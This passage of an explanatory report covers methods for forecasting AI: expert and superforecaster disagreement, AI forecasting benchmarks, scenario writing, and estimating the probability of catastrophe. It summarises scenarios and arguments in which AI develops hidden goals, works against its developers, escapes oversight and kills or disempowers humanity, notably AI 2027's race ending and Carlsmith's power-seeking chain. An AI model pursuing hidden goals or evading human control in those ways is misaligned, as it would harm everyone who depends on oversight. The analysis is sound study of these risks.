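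The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

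These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Eight weeks may be too short to change assumptions like these. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common either view is.

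It does show that a combined number can tell readers very little. The mean of the two final medians is about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Almost no method would produce a number that both camps considered close to their own view, and recruiting more people from one camp would change the result. Publishing both estimates and explaining the difference is more informative.

Whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters can also decide a policy. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used XPT forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered diseases. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, accelerating science is a mistake on the experts' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years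 of present welfare, while the threshold is enormously higher on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but which group to trust is a judgement he has to make outside the model.

### Paying for answers before the event

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts about that year. The XPT offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Clancy explains that it sometimes also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded them for doing so accurately.

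This method can encourage honest effort on questions that nobody can score for decades. Suppose Dana has to predict the median forecast of a separate group whom she can't contact, and the members of that group have to predict hers. If she thinks they are careful and have the same evidence as she does, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. She therefore has a reason to think hard instead of making up a number.

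The objection is that this method rewards conformity. Suppose Dana has found an argument that persuades her the risk is 20%, but she expects the others, who haven't heard it, to say 3%. She will earn more by saying 3%. In the worst case, everyone privately believes 20% but says 3% because they expect everyone else to. They would all be paid for agreeing, and an outsider would mistake their agreement for evidence that the risk is 3%.

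The objection is strongest for the kind of question this report covers, where an unusual argument may be the most valuable thing a forecaster has. Asking participants both what they believe and what they think others will say, as the XPT did, partly answers it. That removes the pressure to hide an unusual belief, but only the prediction about others earns a reward. The adversarial collaboration suggests another limit, because its two groups understood each other well and might have earned the reward by predicting each other's forecasts accurately without getting any closer to the truth.

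LEAP's question about which scenario the panel would choose in 2030 mixed up the probability of each scenario with the share of the panel expected to choose it. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each kind of progress, then adding separate questions that can be scored. This seems better than rewarding people for agreeing with each other and treating their answers as their beliefs.

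### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too. A typical system searches the news, breaks the question into smaller ones, asks several language models for a probability and combines their answers. By late 2026 the best were about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary short-term questions, though there is disagreement about how to compare them.

The claim that AI matches superforecasters first came from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It uses questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction platforms. Early in 2026, superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems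 were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, did better than the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers for its benchmark in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. By contrast, a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the test may be too hard on the AI, because it compares one system with the median of a crowd, which usually beats its individual members. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

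Another problem is that forecasters can copy the current market price, which they see on questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results for all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price. The platform questions are therefore a poor test of whether people or machines add any information beyond what the market price already reflects.

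The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better comparison. Its ten paid professionals answer new questions each season. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts but keep them hidden from the AI systems. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the AI team gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it (*FutureEval Spring Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Its average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for that summer, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from chance.

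Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Wilson also found that adding more systems to a team can make it worse. The ten best systems scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. A large crowd helps only if its members are reasonably good and don't all make the same mistakes.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete; he has been working with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying AI already equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions.

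Alexander also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

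AI forecasters have also been bad at predicting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it then did. Most of the questions in the tests above also resolve within months. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for short-run questions whose answers should change a long-run forecast. An AI system can answer hundreds of these and update its answers every day, while a team of superforecasters might need weeks and thousands of dollars to answer a few.

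## Writing scenarios and judging them

A health ministry can't use a median forecast of when AGI will arrive to work out what its hospitals will need in 2040. Planners in this position often write scenarios, which connect a change in AI to the laws, prices and habits that would change with it.

### Starting from a decision

Suppose the ministry has to decide in 2028 how many extra medical students to fund. Students who start in 2029 will graduate in about 2035, and many will not finish specialist training until the early 2040s. The decision determines what belongs in the scenarios, so they need to cover the law on who may prescribe drugs but hardly need to cover AI's skill at proving theorems.

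The planners next list the drivers, the forces that could change the right number of students. Population ageing is important but fairly predictable, so they include it unchanged in every scenario. Three other drivers are both important and uncertain: how good AI becomes at diagnosing illness and planning treatment, whether the law lets it treat patients without a doctor, and whether cheaper diagnosis leads people to seek more treatment.

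For each of these, the planners pick two contrasting states. AI either matches specialists by 2035 or remains an assistant, the law either lets it treat patients alone or requires a doctor's signature, and demand either jumps or follows its present trend. That makes eight combinations. The planners then check which states fit together. A law that lets AI treat patients alone seems inconsistent with AI that is only an assistant, so they could drop the two combinations that include both. But it is easy to drop too many. A government desperately short of doctors might license mediocre AI anyway, and planners are least likely to have prepared for the combinations that strike them as odd.

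They choose three or four of the six that call for different numbers of students and write the path to each, year by year. In one, AI matches specialists in 2033, insurers start paying for consultations without a doctor in 2034, and by 2038 the country has too many dermatologists but too few surgeons, because AI keeps finding tumours that need surgery. Writing out each year reveals missing steps, such as parliament having to change the law before the insurers can pay.

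The planners also mark the branch points, where events could easily have gone another way, such as a court ruling on who is liable when an AI misses a tumour. Finally, they name early signs that would be much more likely on one path than on the others. A regulator letting AI renew prescriptions by 2030 would be a good sign, but rising spending on medical AI would not, because it would happen on every path.

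### Sets built from critical uncertainties

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows much the same procedure to give officials five futures to test their policies against. The office made its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties (important drivers that are hard to predict) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

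The new set has six uncertainties: AI's capability, how widely people and countries have access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Job losses used to be part of adoption, but the office separated them because people can use AI widely without it replacing workers. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

In the scenario called Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and capability, adoption and job losses all score 1, though a capability score of 1 still means AI well ahead of today's. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, so many more people can misuse them, and the security score is 2 instead of 4. The two scenarios show how different 2030 could be even if the best AI were equally capable. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote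 worker does, but it pushes people out of most of that work only in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has hidden goals that its developers gave it by accident.

Five scenarios can cover only a tiny part of the possibilities, since six uncertainties with five levels each make 15,625 combinations. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, although it acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. None of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. This omission is particularly important because people who expect AI to spread slowly think something like this combination is the most likely future, and a department could test a policy against all five scenarios without considering it.

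The scenarios also stop at 2030, with only a brief outlook to 2040 for each. The outlook for Slow Burn suggests that a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later. Planners who treated a stall in 2030 as proof that AI had peaked would be poorly prepared for a breakthrough in 2036.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them for diversity as well as plausibility. It also gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so finding similar futures in several sets is only weak evidence that those futures are likely.

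### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted *AI 2027* to give a single detailed best guess rather than a set of contrasting futures. They describe writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapping the draft and starting again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

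In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals its AI. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up AI research so much that the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and the resulting AI has the goals the company intended.

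The authors wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland gives two main reasons for adding a good ending in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). They wanted to work out what success would involve, and they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which researchers had much more than a few months to make the AI safe, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. The published good ending therefore depends on a short delay being enough. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, thinks it contains several "wildly optimistic miracles".

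Harms also thinks the story is too smooth, and Lifland partly agrees. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out every surprise. Lifland gives the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. Adding one particular surprise would make the story less probable but more like a real history.

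According to Harms, leaving out surprises also makes AI progress in the story too fast, because surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. A war over Taiwan could set chip production back by years, while few pieces of good luck would save as much time.

The title caused separate problems. Some newspapers confused Kokotajlo's most likely year with his median, which had also been 2027 when the authors started writing in 2024. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a reader objected that, on the authors' own forecasts, events would probably discredit their warning just before people needed it. Someone pointed out in reply that every author put the chance of superhuman programmers by 2027 at about 20% or more. That justifies writing the story but not putting the year in the title, because few readers will take a year in a title to mean a one-in-five chance.

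Other critics criticized the research published with the story. Lifland says that titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, found real faults in the model behind the dates, and that the team corrected them. He rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

### How closely events have followed it

The story contains enough numbers and dates for people to check it. The table compares some of the story's predictions with what Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 and what Lifland and colleagues found in August.

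| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, but in October |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% when the story came out |
| OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |
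| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about four months behind on one index, though the true gap may be larger |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hacking groups by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were probably not that secure |

The authors summarise results like these by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the story. At 75% of the story's pace, an event set 24 months after publication would take 32 months. Their estimate was 65% in February and between 70% and 90% in August.

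These percentages depend on how the authors average the results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Averaging the individual predictions gives more weight to computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15. The authors' published graph of METR's time horizons also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 104% when measured against a typical run of their model that matched the story.

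The results can also change quickly. In February, AI was speeding up AI research by much less than in the story. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put a closely related measure five months ahead of the story. The authors' forecasts have changed direction too. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds that three forecasters who worked on the project's timelines all moved their median dates for superhuman programmers later during 2025. In early 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier again.

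*AI 2027 Tracker*, which is run separately, offers a partial check on the authors' grading. Its owner says that AI agents gather evidence every week, but that he approves each change of status himself. Every prediction has a page showing the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. He uses the authors' grades as one of his reference points, so his results aren't fully independent of theirs.

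The story's predictions have been least accurate on politics and public opinion. The authors say their biggest error was about public concern over AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. In 2025, Harms disagreed in writing with two of their other predictions. He expected the leading companies to stay close together, and he doubted that China would suddenly "wake up". So far he has been right about both. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, because critics can disagree with them precisely enough for someone to check later who was right. Lifland had hoped for more disagreement of this kind and was disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios.

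In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, covering the years up to 2026, that correctly anticipated American limits on chip exports and AI that reasons step by step in writing. Astral Codex Ten notes some errors, such as predicting a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The scenario is evidence of his skill, but people pay attention to it partly because it turned out well, so a fair comparison would include forgotten scenarios from 2021.

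Most of the predictions graded so far come from the least controversial part of *AI 2027*. Many people who think an AI takeover is very unlikely also expected revenue and programming ability to grow quickly. The graded predictions are useful evidence about the speed of AI progress, but little evidence about whether AI will develop hidden goals or kill anyone in 2030.

### A path to a wanted outcome

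The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario written as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. Authors write this kind of scenario by choosing an outcome and working out what would have to happen to reach it.

A plan that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth adopting, because adopting it may raise its chance of success. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance if nobody pushes for it and a 20% chance if both governments try. It will probably fail either way, but trying adds 15 percentage points. Whether that gain justifies trying depends on what the governments would have to give up and what would happen if they failed. A plan that is safe only if every step succeeds is much worse than one that still helps if it stops halfway. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo therefore also discusses the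 most likely alternatives, both good and disastrous.

One reader of the announcement thought the plan's weak point was its politics. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as people who work on AI safety do. The reader also asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal powers and voters might like it. If a takeover is realistic, the plan needs a branch for it.

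The scenario's economic growth is also far above what most economists expect. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year, while the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 3.5% a year for the United States after rapid AI progress. Readers who agree with the economists can still find the treaty useful, but they have little reason to expect that much wealth.

### Role-play exercises

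In a role-play exercise, different people make the decisions, so no single writer has to imagine how everyone will react. In Intelligence Rising, a game that Shahar Avin helped develop, players lead governments and AI companies through several years of AI progress. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators decide what follows. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It found that races between players were destabilising, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

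RAND's Day After AGI exercises begin with a crisis. The players act as senior American national security officials and have to agree on a response before they know everything that has happened. The exercises address a narrower question than Intelligence Rising does, but a more practical one for a government. A government can find out in an afternoon that it has no plan for shutting down a data centre, or that two departments each think the other is responsible.

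Exercises like these are useful for finding moves that nobody had thought of, because the players have different goals. They are poor evidence of how often something will happen. The 43 games shared the same designers and similar rules, and players race more when the rules reward speed, so even a race in every game would be weak evidence that a real one is likely. The players also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong. A planner can use an unexpected move from a game in a scenario, but has to estimate its probability another way.

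### Why detail misleads

The main danger of a good scenario is that readers will overestimate its probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Adding three more details at 90% each lowers that to 8%. But the extra details can make the story more convincing, because they explain how one event leads to the next.

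In the best-known experiment from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" over "Linda is a bank teller." This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

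Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, but that doesn't explain another of their experiments, in which 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference each saw only one version of a question. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this event could happen in fewer ways. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, while the first group had to think of one themselves.

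Writing several scenarios can still lead people to overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists imagined different futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. After thinking through the detailed stories, they gave the possible futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Open-minded specialists who drew on many different ideas were otherwise the better forecasters, but they were the worst affected because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

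Suppose a forecaster starts with 60% for slow progress, 25% for moderate and 15% for rapid. After a day of writing scenarios, she gives them 65%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 145%. She can divide each by 1.45 to get 45%, 31% and 24%, but rapid progress has still risen from 15% to 24% even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Unless writing the scenarios turned up a real argument she had missed, she should go back to her original numbers.

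The opposite mistake is to treat the low probability of a story as the probability of its ending. If five different stories, no two of which can both happen, lead to the same disaster and each has an 11% chance, the disaster has at least a 55% chance. Lifland makes a similar point about the race ending of *AI 2027*. He thinks that once everyone defers to AI with the wrong goals, people will lose control in one way or another, so the biological weapon is only an illustration. Critics who show that the weapon is unlikely haven't shown that the loss of control is. (Lifland himself puts the chance that such AI would kill everyone at under 50%.)

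### What "plausible" can mean

People who write scenarios for planning can reasonably reply that a scenario doesn't have to be likely to be useful. A fire brigade that rehearses a fire on the third floor of a hospital doesn't have to believe that one will start there, because the practice will also help with fires on other floors. For similar reasons, Government Office for Science staff didn't assess how likely their scenarios were and asked only that they be plausible.

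But the fire brigade has already used probability in deciding to rehearse a fire rather than a meteor strike. The British office also used it when it dropped combinations that seemed implausible and described some developments in its findings as "likely" or "expected". Using probability this way is fine, but officials can't tell whether "plausible" excludes anything less likely than one in ten or only things less likely than one in a million.

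If "plausible" means only that a story is consistent and that each event in it has some known way of happening, it rules out very little, because a story with a one-in-a-billion chance can still meet that standard. If it means that the story's probability is above some threshold, nearly every detailed story fails. *AI 2027* had to give the AI one exact set of goals, and Lifland recalls giving that detail alone a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

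The word makes more sense when applied to the whole set of futures that a story represents. The health ministry's scenario, with insurers changing their rules in 2034 and a shortage of surgeons in 2038, will almost certainly not happen as written. But it represents all the futures in which AI can lawfully treat patients on its own before 2038. There might be a 15% chance that one of these futures happens, and most of them would require a similar number of medical students.

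The ministry can find the limits of a family of scenarios by changing one detail at a time. If the right number of students is the same whether insurers start paying in 2034 or 2036, the ministry doesn't need to know how likely either date is. If robots that can operate without a surgeon would halve that number, it has to estimate the probability of those robots or treat them as a separate family. It should also keep some probability for futures that fit none of its scenarios. Rough probabilities are often enough, especially if one policy works tolerably well in every family.

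### When a scenario changes what happens

Like any forecast, a published scenario can change what people do. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation, but readers can still act on it. An official who believes the story's race ending may push for the oversight missing from it, making that ending less likely. An executive might instead see that the leading company gains enormous power and decide to go faster. The story drew much more attention than Lifland had expected, and he says it led many people to start working on AI safety. It is hard to tell whether that effect was larger than any fuel it gave to the race.

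This makes the final result harder to judge. If companies slow down in 2027, critics will say the story was wrong, and the authors could say it worked. A forecast of what happens if nobody acts would avoid some of this argument, as long as the authors also state in advance what would count as acting.

The British office deals with the problem by assuming that the UK government introduces no new policy. This lets officials add a policy and ask what it would change, but it makes the worst scenarios less realistic. In Take-Off, AI gains significant control over critical systems and British ministers still do nothing new. A real government would probably respond, perhaps badly, and its response could affect the outcome as much as the AI does.

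### A checklist

Someone who reads a scenario about AI in the 2030s can judge it with a few questions:

1. Is it a prediction, a way to prepare or a proposal, and what decision is it supposed to help with?
2. Which steps does the ending depend on? Give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them.
3. How else could the same ending come about?
4. What family of futures does the story represent, how probable is that family, and do the probabilities of all the families add up to no more than 100%?
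5. Does anything surprising happen, and do governments, companies and voters react to it?
6. Which details would change the decision if they were different?
7. What should happen in the next two years if the story is on course, and would people who reject it expect the same thing?
8. Who will grade it, and did the authors say beforehand what would count against it?

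## Estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe

AI has never destroyed a civilisation, so forecasters can't calculate the probability of such a catastrophe from past cases. They have to estimate it in other ways, such as by examining the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, considering how people might avoid one, or asking people who have studied the question. These methods tend to err in different directions.

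### Multiplying the steps to disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2070. He considered AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that plans with a realistic idea of what power would let it do. He divided the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

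| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a reasonable cost | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
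| Some of the AI that people use does seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may already have led to precautions |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still be able to contain it |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI might create a good future anyway |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so it needn't kill everyone. Multiplying the six numbers gives

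0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a chain this long, small changes to each step can double the total. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

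A chain of premises lets readers replace any probability they disagree with. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith describes how Good Judgment had superforecasters assign their own probabilities to the premises.

The main objection is that long chains make disasters look too unlikely. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen. The most important is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. A disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the true probability is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is 36.5%. Once the first thing has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, so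 the second should have a probability of 82%, and the third should have a probability of 89% if the second also goes wrong.

Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the estimate, because few people like to say that anything is more than 95% likely, and twenty steps at 95% each multiply to only 36%. A disaster could also happen without all the steps, for example if somebody built dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this. His total also leaves out disasters caused by people deliberately misusing AI.

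He checked for the second problem by shortening the argument to three steps (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he already knew the six-step answer. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide conditions that must all be met.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what it would take for a catastrophe to happen. The reviewer would instead ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This treats safety as the outcome that requires several things to go right, which tends to produce higher estimates of the risk.

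### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take a similar approach in *AI Survival Stories* (2026). Their framing also puts more of the burden of proof on optimists. They describe four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that would try to destroy us (oversight).

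Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Other views give very different results:

| | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
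|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI to account for. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of working in that case.

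These estimates cover the next few thousand years, and every way of surviving is less reliable over such a long period. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 86% over 2,000 years but only 2% over twenty. A technical plateau is also much more likely to last until 2046 than for millennia. Answering the same four questions for the 2030s and 2040s should therefore give a much lower estimate. "Destroyed" is also used broadly here, to include a drastic fall in population and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.

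The philosopher Leonard Dung raises the more general problem that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of which don't share human goals. Humans can't control them, but no single system can take over because the others would stop it. Adding an "anything else" category wouldn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of.

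Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, and they are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth way to survive. If it had a 20% chance of working when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%. But they doubt that their list omits much. They compare it to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party (illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter), which would rarely leave out the real one. The comparison is weak because the party list draws on experience, which nobody has of a civilisation living alongside superhuman AI.

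Dung suggests using both methods. Leaving out ways to survive leads to an overestimate of the risk, and leaving out routes to disaster leads to an underestimate, so the true risk should lie between the two estimates. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, they have made a mistake. But both estimates have to cover the same event and period, so Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6.25% over thousands of years don't show that the risk is between 5% and 6.25%. The bounds also depend on the individual probabilities being about right, which even a complete list doesn't guarantee.

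### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument has a serious flaw could easily be much greater than one in a billion.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or not, so

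P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one of them times the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report provides only P(X|A), which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. Then

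P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so even if that estimate were ten times too high, correcting it would hardly change the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. Cappelen and colleagues also made a small error. They calculate that someone who gives each of four ways of surviving a chance between 5% and 25% should put the risk of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should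 be 32% (0.75⁴).

One of Ord and colleagues' examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had put the chance of the collider creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The argument did contain an error. It hadn't accounted for people only being able to find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the time anyone noticed, the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

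One objection is that a flaw in the argument behind an estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is right for moderate probabilities, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be much higher. Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

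P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is the hardest term to estimate. If it were only one in a million, the total probability would be two in a billion instead of one in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what its value should be for colliders. The formula shows that the report's estimate is too precise to be believed, but it can't provide a good replacement.

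Adding a second, independent argument for safety reduces the risk of relying on a flawed argument more than making the first argument's estimate more precise. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that both are. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues' main example, used this approach. In theory, any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong and such black holes could be dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

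For AI, the correction matters most to people who think the risk is tiny. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction this century. She is 95% sure the argument is right and would say 1% if it were wrong. Her estimate should then be about 0.05%, which is 500 times her original figure. The correction changes Carlsmith's 5% much less, and could raise or lower it. If he were 80% sure of his reasoning, his estimate should be 4.2% if he would otherwise say 1%, and 8% if he would otherwise say 20%.

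### What the panels estimated

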